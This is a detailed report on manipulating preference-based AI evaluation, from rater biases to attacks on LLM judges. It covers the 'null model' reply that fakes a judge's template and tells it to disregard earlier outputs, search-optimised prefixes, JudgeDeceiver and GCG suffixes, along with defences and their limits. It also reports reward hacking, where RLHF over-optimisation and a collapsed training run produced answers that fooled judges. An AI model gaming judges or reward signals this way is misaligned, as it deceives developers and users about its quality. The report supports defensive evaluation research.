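# How preference-based evaluation of AI systems can be manipulated, and how to defend it

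## How preference-based evaluation works and where it can be influenced

In preference-based evaluation, a person or a model judges which of two AI outputs is better, without checking either against a known correct answer. Developers use it to rank and train language models. The evaluator can be a paid rater, a volunteer voting on a website, or an LLM judge (a large language model prompted or trained to compare or score other models' outputs). The best-known voting website is Chatbot Arena, which began at Berkeley in 2023 and is now called Arena.

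An evaluator's preference can change even when the quality of the answers doesn't, which leaves room for manipulation. Manipulation here means deliberately making an evaluator favour a chosen output or model for reasons other than its quality. The target model is the one whose answers or ranking the manipulator wants to raise or lower.

### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for studying how models learn from feedback, included a request for toys that encourage imaginative play among its prompts for testing chatbots. This request has no answer key. One model might name five toys in a single sentence, while another might list fifteen with a line of explanation for each.

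In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two answers and picks one. Dubois and colleagues asked screened crowdworkers to make these choices by considering helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and their own taste. The workers could call an answer better or only slightly better, but the researchers reduced every choice to a 0 or a 1. The record therefore holds the prompt, the two answers and the verdict, but not the reason for it, so a vote for a longer list looks the same whether the rater found its suggestions more useful or merely liked its appearance.

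An LLM judge receives the same material as text. A developer writes a template with instructions, often a rubric (the written criteria for the evaluator to apply), and empty slots for the prompt and the answers. Software fills the slots, sends the whole text to the judge and extracts a verdict from the reply. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security literature, adds that the template may also contain a few worked examples from which the judge infers what a good verdict looks like. In many templates, only headings and punctuation separate the developer's instructions from the answers being evaluated.

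The main alternative is pointwise scoring, in which the evaluator grades each answer on its own on a scale. Al Masoud and colleagues also distinguish a listwise form, in which the judge ranks three or more answers at once.

### Why open-ended answers need this method

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but few people use chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), a post from the research group that started Chatbot Arena, describes traditional benchmarks as often static or closed-ended. It lists three requirements for a better benchmark: it should separate strong models from weak ones, reflect what people prefer in real use, and change often enough that developers cannot simply fit their models to the test.

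Human verdicts meet the second requirement most directly, but they are slow and expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have people evaluate a single model on 805 prompts. They put the price of a thousand human comparisons at $300, against $12 for a pool of 13 LLM judges built on GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The pool agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, and an additional human rater did so 66% of the time, so by this measure the pool was about as good as one more person. Both figures are low, given that tossing a coin would produce 50%. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a single verdict is weak evidence of quality.

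A newly released model may need weeks or months to collect enough human votes, according to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025). An LLM judge can finish within hours of release, when a good score has the most promotional value.

### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest way to combine verdicts is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a reference answer. It works well when every model is compared with the same reference. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, GPT-4 was instructed to keep its answers short, and it beat text-davinci-003 in 79% of comparisons judged by LLMs and about 70% of those judged by people.

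On a public voting site, models meet many different opponents, and a win against a strong one should count for more. The Bradley-Terry model handles this. It gives each model a strength *s* and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths under which the recorded verdicts are most probable. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the zero point is a matter of convention. Leaderboards commonly stretch the scale so that a gap of 400 points stands for odds of ten to one, which turns the formula into

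$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* is the rating a reader sees. With ratings of 1300 and 1250 the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is about 0.75, and 1/1.75 is about 0.57. Leaving ties aside, the first model should win about 57 comparisons in every 100.

The same formula can convert a win rate into a rating gap, which gives an idea of what an attacker stands to gain. If something other than quality leads evaluators to choose a model 54% of the time over an equally good one, the formula puts that model about 28 points ahead on those comparisons. Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable, and a 5-point gap corresponds to a win probability of only 50.7%. A small but consistent bias can therefore change the order of closely matched models. Because the fit uses all comparisons together, a change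 in the verdicts on one pair can also shift the ratings of models outside that pair.

### From verdicts to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the verdicts to train a model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating them, prefer. The developer first builds a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the network until its rewards, used as the strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula, predict the recorded verdicts. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that earn a high reward, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

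In the AlpacaFarm experiments with human feedback, this procedure raised a small model's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 44% to 55%. But beyond a certain point, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which the chatbot learns to exploit the ways the reward model differs from human preference. The answers also got longer, from an average of 278 characters for the starting model to 570 when the highest-reward answer was picked from 16 attempts.

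Reward models are also used in ranking. In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEval to rate new models before enough people have voted on them. According to Arena, a reward model trained on millions of human votes scores each answer separately, and software converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. That probability then counts as a vote in a Bradley-Terry ranking. For models released after April 2026, the resulting order correlated above 0.98 with the order from live votes. Any bias the reward model learned from past voters also carries over into the ranking.

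### Four benchmarks and their users

Most published experiments on manipulation concern a handful of benchmarks. The settings below for the three automatic benchmarks are the ones Zheng and colleagues tested. The judge in each case was GPT-4-1106-Preview, a model from late 2023.

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses the 805 prompts that Dubois and colleagues assembled for AlpacaFarm. The judge, GPT-4-1106-Preview, compares each answer with one of its own. The headline figure is a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically adjusted to remove the advantage of longer answers.

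Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts, which LMSYS drew from live Chatbot Arena traffic. It also uses pairwise comparisons, and reports a model's win rate against an earlier model, GPT-4-0314.

MT-Bench is the smallest of the three, with 80 prompts. Its judge scores pointwise, giving each answer a grade from 1 to 10.

Chatbot Arena uses human votes to score models. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad". The site pools the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. It later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena, announcing the second change on 28 January 2026.

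On 29 June 2026, the site's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had annualised revenue above $100 million, with more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. AI laboratories are among the heaviest users of the results. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit" before releasing it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). LMArena told its voters in June 2025 that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Outside the industry, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the Arena leaderboard in its chapter on technical performance.

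The votes vary in quality. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 in *Who Defines "Best"?*. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming, which suggests that software developers influence the ranking out of proportion to their share of the public. More than a thousand prompts were only greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79% of those cases even though most models reply to greetings in much the same way.

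### Bias and manipulation

A bias is a tendency in the evaluator that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. Position bias is the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, and length bias is the tendency to prefer a longer answer even when it is no better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds concreteness bias, in which the evaluator favours a lower-quality answer because it contains numbers and technical terms. A confident tone can have the same effect.

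Position bias is easier to measure, since a researcher only has to swap the answers and ask again. Dubois and colleagues randomised the order in 2023 because their LLM judges often preferred whichever answer came first. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that judges still favour the first position. People seem less prone to this bias. In the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues examined, the two positions won 35.8% and 36.7% of the time, and the rest were ties.

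Human and LLM judges both tend to prefer longer answers. In the AlpacaFarm study, crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and LLM judges 64%. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. These percentages overstate the bias by an unknown amount, because longer answers can also be more complete. Mikhailov and colleagues came closer to isolating the bias. They collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and ten of their twelve LLM judges chose the longer answer more often than the human annotators did. The strength of this preference varied with the language and with which quality was being judged.

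The pattern is similar in spoken dialogue, where *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a lean towards longer responses of 12.9% in human raters and 17.3% in LLM judges. Pointwise scores can also rise with length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which deals with medical answers, a doubling of length was associated with a rise in the rubric score of 0.59 on one set of questions and 1.23 on six-turn conversations. Part of this association may reflect fuller answers.

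Manipulation begins when someone exploits a bias of this kind or creates a new one. The AlpacaFarm study accidentally demonstrated how much there is to exploit. ChatGPT beat text-davinci-003 in 61% of the judges' comparisons when instructed to stay under 1,000 characters, and in 89% without the limit and with a slightly different set of LLM judges. Nobody was trying to manipulate the results, and the limit had a practical purpose, but a developer who knew of the effect could deliberately exploit it by telling a model to write at length. An attacker could also create a new bias, for instance by slipping examples into a judge's training data until the judge favours a phrase that previously had no effect on its choices.

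Manipulation differs from accidental bias in intent, which the verdicts do not record. A model that drifts towards long answers during RLHF may gain the same undeserved wins, and cause the same leaderboard error, as one whose developer sought those wins deliberately. Intent still matters for defence, because a statistical correction for a known bias may fail against someone who searches for biases that nobody has measured.

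### Five points of entry

An attacker can interfere with a comparison at five places: the answer, the judge, the votes, the choice of what to submit, and the human rater. Each requires a different kind of access.

The answer is the most exposed part of the evaluation, since anyone who enters a model in a benchmark controls what it writes. An attacker can reword an answer to suit the judge's taste or insert text that the judge treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. Neither requires much further access. Zheng and colleagues assumed an attacker who could query the judge through its public interface but could not see its internal parameters or the benchmark's prompts. Giving the same reply to every prompt still achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

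Tampering with the judge usually requires more privileged access. To change its instructions, an attacker must be able to edit the template or influence the wording of the rubric. To change its training, an attacker may only need to contribute examples to a dataset that the judge's developer collects from outside. If the judge works in a conversation, anyone who can reply can also dispute its verdict.

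Anyone with a browser can cast a public vote. LMArena makes rigging harder by showing answers without the models' names. An attacker must first work out which answer comes from the target model, then cast enough votes to affect the results without being noticed.

Only model developers can choose which versions to submit. If they are allowed to test unreleased versions and see the results, they can publish the one that scored best. This can influence the ranking even when every answer and vote is genuine. Pre-release testing is ordinary practice, and Arena counted more than 300 such tests by April 2025, alongside some 400 public models.

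An attacker who wants to steer a human rater needs control over what the rater sees. A developer who trains a chatbot on people's ratings controls the chatbot's answers, and the designer of a voting page controls the layout. A rater's ability to resist depends partly on time and expertise. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators earned about $25 an hour, spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair and checked facts when they needed to, whereas a visitor to a public leaderboard can vote after a glance.

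## A constant reply that topped automatic benchmarks

In October 2024, Zheng and colleagues reported top benchmark scores for a "null model", a program that has no trained parameters and returns the same text for every prompt. They published the full study in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The attacker could query the judge but couldn't see its parameters or the test prompts. The attack did rely on the judge's template, which was public. Hiding the test prompts made the task harder but the result more general, because a reply that wins on unseen prompts doesn't depend on their details.

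### Why plain persuasion failed

Zheng and colleagues began with simple persuasive replies, written with help from ChatGPT. They submitted each one as the null model's only answer to all 805 AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts. In some replies they told the judge to pick a particular label, and in others they claimed that the response was accurate, complete and in line with the latest scoring rules.

The judge, GPT-4-1106-Preview, gave these replies win rates below 1%. It compared each one with a real answer from the same GPT-4 model, and self-praise did not make up for failing to answer the prompt. Zheng and colleagues also adapted three earlier attacks, which other researchers had designed for use on real answers, to stand alone. These did no better, with a highest win rate of 0.6%.

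### How the reply imitated the template

AlpacaEval 2.0's template puts the prompt under one heading and the two answers under another. It encloses each answer in brackets and quotation marks, and labels the first "m" and the second "M". The judge responds with only the label of the better answer.

Zheng and colleagues wrote a reply that copied this layout. It opened with punctuation that appeared to end the null model's answer, then told the judge to disregard the outputs above. It then presented a fake evaluation, which contained two blank answers and a new prompt asking for no output. The blank answers had the same two labels as the real ones, in reverse order. If the judge mistook the fake evaluation for the real one, it compared the two blanks instead of comparing the null model's text with GPT-4's answer.

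The reversed labels mattered because AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers. When the null model came second, its real label was M, and the counterfeit pair also began with a blank labelled M. The two blanks were identical, and the judge, GPT-4-1106-Preview, tended to favour whichever answer came first. It therefore chose M, and AlpacaEval recorded a win for the null model.

When the null model came first, its label was m, and GPT-4's real answer appeared after the counterfeit material with the label M. By then the judge had processed a prompt for no output, which the blank labelled m followed exactly and GPT-4's full answer seemed to violate. The judge chose m, which was again the null model.

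Randomising the order therefore didn't stop this reply, which exploited position bias in one order and the judge's respect for instructions in the other.

This explanation is inferred, because the judge returned only a letter without any reasoning, but a further test supports it. Zheng and colleagues made two cruder versions of the reply, each with fewer of the template's headings and stock sentences. The crudest had a length-controlled win rate of 16.9% and the intermediate one 38.8%, compared with 76.8% for the full imitation.

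A human reader would notice at once that the reply doesn't address the prompt. Someone who asked for toys that encourage imaginative play would receive a string of brackets, an instruction to ignore something, and what looks like a blank form. Zheng and colleagues assumed that human raters would never choose such a reply and did not test this.

### What random search added

In the final stage, Zheng and colleagues put a short run of tokens (words or fragments of words) in front of the structured reply and improved it by trial and error. At each step a program replaced one randomly chosen token with another, queried the judge, and kept the change if the result was no worse. The aim was to find the prefix *s* that minimised

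$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P(\text{null model wins} \mid \text{prompt } j, s)$$

Each term shrinks towards zero as the judge becomes more certain that the null model has won prompt *j*. Summing the terms favours a prefix that works across many prompts over one that works very well on a single prompt. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, so the search did not use the benchmark's questions. The finished prefix was a jumble of code fragments and words from several languages.

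The search used the judge's probabilities as well as its verdicts. The probabilities let an attacker detect small improvements, such as a rise in the chance of winning from 10% to 12%, even when the verdict is still a loss. A judge that returned only its verdict would give the search much less information.

For AlpacaEval 2.0, the search ran for 384 steps on ten prompts, which comes to 3,840 comparisons, or 7,680 if each step tried both answer orders. According to the project's documentation, copied in ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a full run of 805 comparisons costs less than $10. At that rate, the search would have cost about $50 to $100.

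The table compares the stages with the best results on the leaderboard before 1 October 2024. The judge is GPT-4-1106-Preview throughout.

| Entry on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured reply, crudest version | 16.9% | 5.8% |
| Structured reply, intermediate version | 38.8% | 18.3% |
| Structured reply, full version | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Full version with random search | 86.5% | 76.9% |
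| Best verified model | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| Best community result | 78.5% | 77.6% |

The length correction accounts for part of the null model's lead. It raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to ecosyste.ms, but it also raises the scores of short answers to offset their presumed disadvantage. Because the null model's reply was short, the correction added 17 points to the structured version's score and almost 10 to the searched version's. On raw win rates, the searched version falls just behind the best community result.

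### The other two benchmarks

Arena-Hard-Auto's template has more steps. The judge, GPT-4-1106-Preview, had to write its own answer to the prompt, compare both submissions with it, explain its assessment and choose one of five verdicts. Zheng and colleagues adapted the reply to make it look as if the original comparison had ended in a tie and a new one had begun, with instructions for the judge to skip its own answer and the explanation.

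This version won 67.2% of comparisons without random search and 83.0% with it. The best verified model won 82.6%, and the margins of error overlap, so the null model matched it. Requiring the judge to reason before deciding gave little protection here, because the requirement was just more text in the template that the reply could contradict.

MT-Bench grades each answer on its own, so there was no position bias to exploit. The counterfeit question again called for no output, so a blank answer satisfied it. The null model's average grade was 7.75 out of 10 with the structured reply and 9.55 after the search, compared with 8.96 for the best verified model. These grades cover only the first turn of each conversation. The attack could therefore work without position bias, as long as the judge accepted the counterfeit question as the real one.

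### Open judges resisted the structure but not the search

Zheng and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval experiment with two of Meta's openly available models as judges, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They first checked the models' judgments against those of human raters. The 70B model agreed with the majority of raters 68.8% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 (69.2%) and slightly more often than an individual human (65.7%). The 8B model agreed 56.0% of the time.

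The structured reply's length-controlled win rate was only 2.9% with the 8B judge and 0.4% with the 70B judge, but random search raised these figures to 95.4% and 95.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did answer the prompts, scored 48.1% and 30.5% with the same judges.

This search was much longer, at 8,192 steps, and it also succeeded with two other open models. With Mistral-7B-Instruct and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct as judges, the structured reply had a win rate below 1%, but adding the optimised string raised it to 99.9% and 95.3% respectively. All these runs kept the copied layout, so they don't show whether the search needed it. The layout was necessary with GPT-4, where an optimised string without it had almost no effect.

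Keeping the test prompts secret barely helped. When Zheng and colleagues let the search use the benchmark's own prompts, the win rates with the Llama judges rose to 99.8% and 99.4%, only about four points higher than without them.

### Does following instructions well make a judge easier to fool?

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the structured reply worked on GPT-4 but not Llama-3 because GPT-4 was better at following instructions. The reply works only if the judge follows the instruction to ignore the earlier outputs and then applies the fake prompt. A weaker model may miss that instruction and rate the reply as a bad answer.

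The evidence comes from four OpenAI judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and three versions of GPT-4. Each judge's own AlpacaEval score served as the measure of its instruction following, and judges with higher scores gave the null model a higher probability of winning. The structured reply scored 76.8% with GPT-4-1106-Preview as the judge but only 13.5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106.

Four models from one company are a small sample, and Zheng and colleagues developed the reply for GPT-4-1106-Preview, which might make that judge the most susceptible regardless of its other abilities. The version produced by search transferred even worse, with a win rate of 0.4% from GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, which suggests that much of what the search found was specific to one judge.

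Position bias is another possible explanation for the Llama result. In one of the two orders, the structured reply depends on the judge preferring the first of two identical answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct strongly favored the last answer, which would turn the trick against the null model. In the other order, the trick depends on the judge's obedience. The structured reply did raise the null model's chances with Llama in that order, but not enough to win, so position bias cannot be the whole explanation either.

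Results from other attacks also count against a general rule that better models are easier to fool. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five judges against several kinds of injected text. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were among the harder judges to manipulate, with attack success rates of 25.3% to 45.7%, while the most effective attack reached 73.8% on another judge. Zheng and colleagues' suggestion is plausible for a reply that works only if the judge follows its instructions, but weaker judges aren't necessarily safer, given how well random search worked against the Llama models.

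### Hiding the template

Keeping the real template private and publishing only paraphrases of it may be a weak defence. Zheng and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the AlpacaEval 2.0 template four times, ran the random search on the rewritten versions, and tested the resulting reply on the official template, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge. The reply's length-controlled win rate was 92.1%, about three points lower than when the attacker knew the official template.

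The defence was weak as tested because the four paraphrases changed only the wording. They kept the original headings, brackets, field names and one-letter labels, which the structured reply imitates. A benchmark that also hid its layout, or changed it between comparisons, would be harder to attack, and the poor results of the two cruder imitations on GPT-4 suggest that the accuracy of the imitation matters. Zheng and colleagues did not test such a benchmark. They also used a judge on which the structure alone had almost no success, so the experiment provides little evidence about how GPT-4 would have performed with a private template.

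Later work suggests that the choice of template does matter. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared attacks and defences on a range of judges and found that robustness varied substantially with the template. Al Masoud and colleagues put the effect at up to 40 percentage points.

### Filtering by perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a passage of *n* tokens it is

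$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the language model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Ordinary prose has a low value, and random strings have a high one.

Zheng and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, over windows of 32 tokens, so that a short burst of nonsense couldn't go undetected in a longer normal passage. They set the cut-off at the highest value among GPT-4-1106-Preview's normal answers, which ensured that the filter would reject none of them but also made it lenient.

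The structured reply passed the filter, which flags improbable text, and its win rate stayed at 76.8%. It probably passed because long runs of the same bracket are easy to predict and the rest of the reply is mostly plain English sentences copied from the template. The searched prefix, with its unrelated fragments, is closer to what such a filter is designed to catch, but Zheng and colleagues gave a win rate under the filter only for the handwritten version.

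*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reached a similar conclusion about another search-based attack. Perplexity checks, instruction filters and content moderation each missed a significant share of the attempts. Combining them helped but did not solve the problem.

Two other defences in the ICLR paper changed the judge's input. The first added a sentence telling GPT-4-1106-Preview to prioritise the first instruction. This lowered the structured reply's length-controlled win rate from 76.8% to 62.5%, which was still higher than the best verified model's.

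The second defence, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in a text to break attacks that depend on exact wording. Inserting or swapping characters at a rate of 20% reduced the null model's win rate to about zero. But swapping just 1.25% of the characters in GPT-4o's normal answers also brought their win rate close to zero, so the defence was useless for ranking.

A much simpler check, flagging any submission whose answers are all identical, would have caught the null model. AlpacaEval takes all of a model's answers in one file, so software could do this easily. A more careful attacker could evade the check by adding the cheating text to real answers, which differ from prompt to prompt. Zheng and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5's answers, and after the search the combination won more than 90% of comparisons with both Llama judges. To catch this, the check would have to look for passages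 repeated across otherwise different answers.

### Newer judges

AlpacaEval's documentation advises against using the benchmark in place of human evaluation for important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Development has since slowed. As of 2 August 2026, the project had gone 358 days without an update, according to OpenTrain's *Length Controlled AlpacaEval*, a page that tracks research code.

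*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to retesting the null model. It compares its own attack with rival methods, including the null model, using five newer judges. The null model raised the average score by 1.09 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.06 with o3-mini, 0.88 with Qwen3-235B, 0.74 with Llama-3.3-70B and 0.42 with DeepSeek-R1.

These gains show that the technique still had some effect on judges from 2025, but they can't be compared with the original 86.5%. The experiments used both nine-point grades and pairwise verdicts converted to numbers, and Yang and colleagues do not explain whether the null text replaced a real answer or accompanied one. They also made only one attempt, with no search tailored to each judge. Zheng and colleagues' results with the Llama models suggest that such a search could make a large difference.

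Detection has improved more clearly. When Yang and colleagues ran an LLM-based detector from OpenAI on the attacked answers, it caught all the prompt-injection baselines, among which they list the null model. A language model can recognise instructions addressed to the judge, which perplexity does not measure. But the test did not cover attackers who might search for wording that deceives both the detector and the judge.

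Constant replies have also fooled newer judges in a related task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that check an answer against a known correct one and return yes or no. This isn't preference-based evaluation, but it uses the same kind of model in a similar role. They discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. Without anyone designing the trick, the model in training had stopped solving problems and was producing only the sort of stock phrase that introduces a worked solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these replies correct.

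Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such replies, some just a punctuation mark, on five sets of reasoning questions. GPT-4o wrongly accepted them 14.6% of the time on average, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%. On each model's worst combination of reply and question set, the rates were 53.6%, 57.7% and 37.3%, respectively. None of the replies imitated a template or instructed the judge.

These results also suggest that more capable judges are not always easier to fool. Among Qwen2.5 judges, the smallest model had the lowest error rate, but it could barely judge at all. The error rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

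Retraining the judge worked better than changing how it was used. Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts sometimes helped and sometimes made matters worse. Zhao and colleagues instead took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each to its first sentence, labelled the fragments as wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten replies 0.1% of the time on average and agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

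## Text inserted into an answer to sway the judge

The null model in the previous section ignored the prompt. An attacker can instead start with a real answer and add text aimed at the judge, such as an instruction, a fake evaluation, or a few words that mean little to a person but raise the score the judge gives.

Two groups ran the first experiments in 2024. Developers have since replaced the judges those groups tested, so the numbers are out of date, but later studies still build on both methods.

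### A universal phrase learned on a small model

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for a universal phrase, a short string of words that would raise the score of any text it was added to the end of. They assumed the attacker could not experiment on the real judge, so they used FlanT5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters, as a stand-in for the search.

A program built the phrase one word at a time, up to four words. At each step, it tried every word in an English word list at the end of some sample texts and kept the one that raised the average score most. It needed only 40 news summaries or 24 chat replies as samples.

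With pointwise scoring, the four-word phrase worked almost perfectly on FlanT5-XL. Each news article had 16 machine-written summaries, and the researchers added the phrase to one summary at a time, leaving the other 15 unchanged. The phrase raised the average score from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 and improved the attacked summary's average rank from 8.5 to 1.03. In pairwise comparison, the corresponding phrase raised the average probability of winning from 50% to only 51.3%. The best of the four pairwise phrases raised it to 57.1%.

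Part of this difference arises because the 16 summarising systems had average scores between 3.61 and 3.79 before the attack, so a gain of one point was enough to overtake nearly all of them. Raina and colleagues also suggest that a pointwise judge is easier to manipulate because it assesses only one text. A pairwise judge compares two answers, so the inserted phrase has to work regardless of what the other answer contains.

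They tested another possible explanation for the pairwise judge's resistance, which was that it saw each pair in both orders. The phrase therefore had to make the label "A" more likely when the attacked text came first and less likely when it came second. To remove this conflict, they fixed the attacked text in one position and searched again. The best average rank was then 6.17, compared with 6.97 when the judge saw both orders. Both are far from the 1.03 reached under pointwise scoring, so swapping the order explains little of the resistance. The researchers left the rest unexplained.

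The phrases transferred unevenly to larger judges. When judges scored how well a chat reply continued the conversation, a phrase learned on FlanT5-XL inflated the scores from Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. When they scored the overall quality of summaries, it raised Llama-2-7B's average from 3.74 to 4.44 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52. An attacker who cannot query the real judge therefore risks lowering the score.

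Raina and colleagues proposed using perplexity to detect the phrases. On a test set where half the texts were attacked, their filter had F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.82. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that were attacked) with recall (the share of attacked texts the filter flagged). Flagging every text would have scored 0.67, so these scores are less impressive than they look. For one two-word phrase, the filter had a recall of 99% and a precision of 54%, so it also flagged about 85% of the clean summaries.

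### JudgeDeceiver and unknown rivals

In *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) attacked the harder target, a judge that picks the best of several answers. In their attack, JudgeDeceiver, the attacker knows the question and the judge's template but not the rival answers or how many there are. The attack also needs the judge's gradients, which show how changes to the input would affect the output, so it applies most directly to open models.

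To replace the missing rivals, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write stand-in answers to the question. They then optimised a sequence of 20 tokens, written δ, to attach to the chosen answer. The search minimised

$$L(\delta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{aligned}}(\delta) + \beta\,L_{\text{enhancement}}(\delta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{perplexity}}(\delta)$$

where α, β and λ set the weight of each part:

- **Aligned** is the negative log-probability that the judge writes a full sentence naming the chosen answer as the winner. It turns "win the comparison" into a specific text for the search to aim at.
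- **Enhancement** is the same quantity for the option label alone. The label is one token in a longer sentence, but it decides the verdict, so this term gives it extra weight.
- **Perplexity** is the perplexity of the inserted sequence. It steers the search away from obvious gibberish that a filter might flag.

The program summed this loss over every position the chosen answer could occupy. It used the gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tried a sample of them and kept the best. Once the sequence won in every position, the program added another set of stand-in rivals and continued. In the first version of the paper, summing the loss over positions makes the attack work in any position, although Al Masoud and colleagues credit the enhancement term.

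Shi and colleagues tested 20 hand-picked questions, each with 50 rival answers from a range of models. JudgeDeceiver's success rate was 88% to 89% with OpenChat-3.5 as the judge and 91% to 93% with Mistral-7B. A handwritten sentence praising the answer succeeded roughly 10% and 20% of the time, respectively. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B chose the praised answer 18.8% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time did it choose that answer in both orders of presentation, so nearly all of those wins came from position bias. JudgeDeceiver won in both orders in 79% to 87% of cases.

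On one question with Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the full objective, 87% without the aligned term, and 84% without the enhancement term. Removing the perplexity term, which makes the inserted text look more natural, raised the success rate slightly, to 98%.

The attack's success depended somewhat on the number of rival answers. A sequence optimised on sets of four answers won 98% of the time in sets of four but 79% in sets of five. Each sequence was also specific to one question, unlike a universal phrase, so the attack is better suited to a public benchmark than to one with secret prompts.

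In a later version of the paper, Shi and colleagues extended the attack to search engines, tool selection and training on AI feedback. They found perplexity filters insufficient as a defense, whether applied to the whole text or to short windows of it. Known-answer detection was also insufficient. This method gives a model a small task with a known answer and checks whether the suspect text disrupts the task.

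*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a more direct way to get past perplexity checks. The attack samples short continuations from the judge's own next-token predictions, so the inserted tokens are probable from the start. It was tested on six Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that answered yes or no instead of comparing answers. The combined false-positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 pairings of judge and dataset.

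### Attacking the verdict or the written justification

Many judges explain their choice, and an attacker may also want the explanation to look convincing. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) compared two kinds of optimised suffix. The first was meant to make the desired verdict more likely and the opposite verdict less likely. The second was also meant to fill the judge's justification with favourable words, such as "accurate", and keep out unfavourable ones.

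Both used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a general method for finding strings that push a model towards a chosen output. The judges were two small open models, and the answers came from MT-Bench.

| Text added to the losing answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Shuffled tokens from successful attacks | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Handwritten instruction or praise | 5.1% | 5.4% |
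| Suffix aimed at the justification | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Suffix aimed at the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

In the experiment's controls, extra text alone changed almost nothing, and the attack's tokens in a different order had only slightly more effect, so the effect came from the specific sequence.

The comparison between the two aims is less fair. One attack aimed only to change the verdict, while the other also aimed to change the justification, but Maloyan and colleagues counted a success only when the verdict changed. They did not report how often the justification became more favourable, or whether readers would have found it credible. The experiment therefore shows that targeting the verdict is the better way to change it, but provides little evidence of how well an attacker can disguise the change. The researchers also did not swap the order of the answers, so position bias may have affected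 all the rates.

### Handwritten commands and five judges

Unlike an optimised string, a written command doesn't require many queries or access to the judge's internals. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) compared the two approaches on five judges. Its figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus match those quoted in the previous section from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*.

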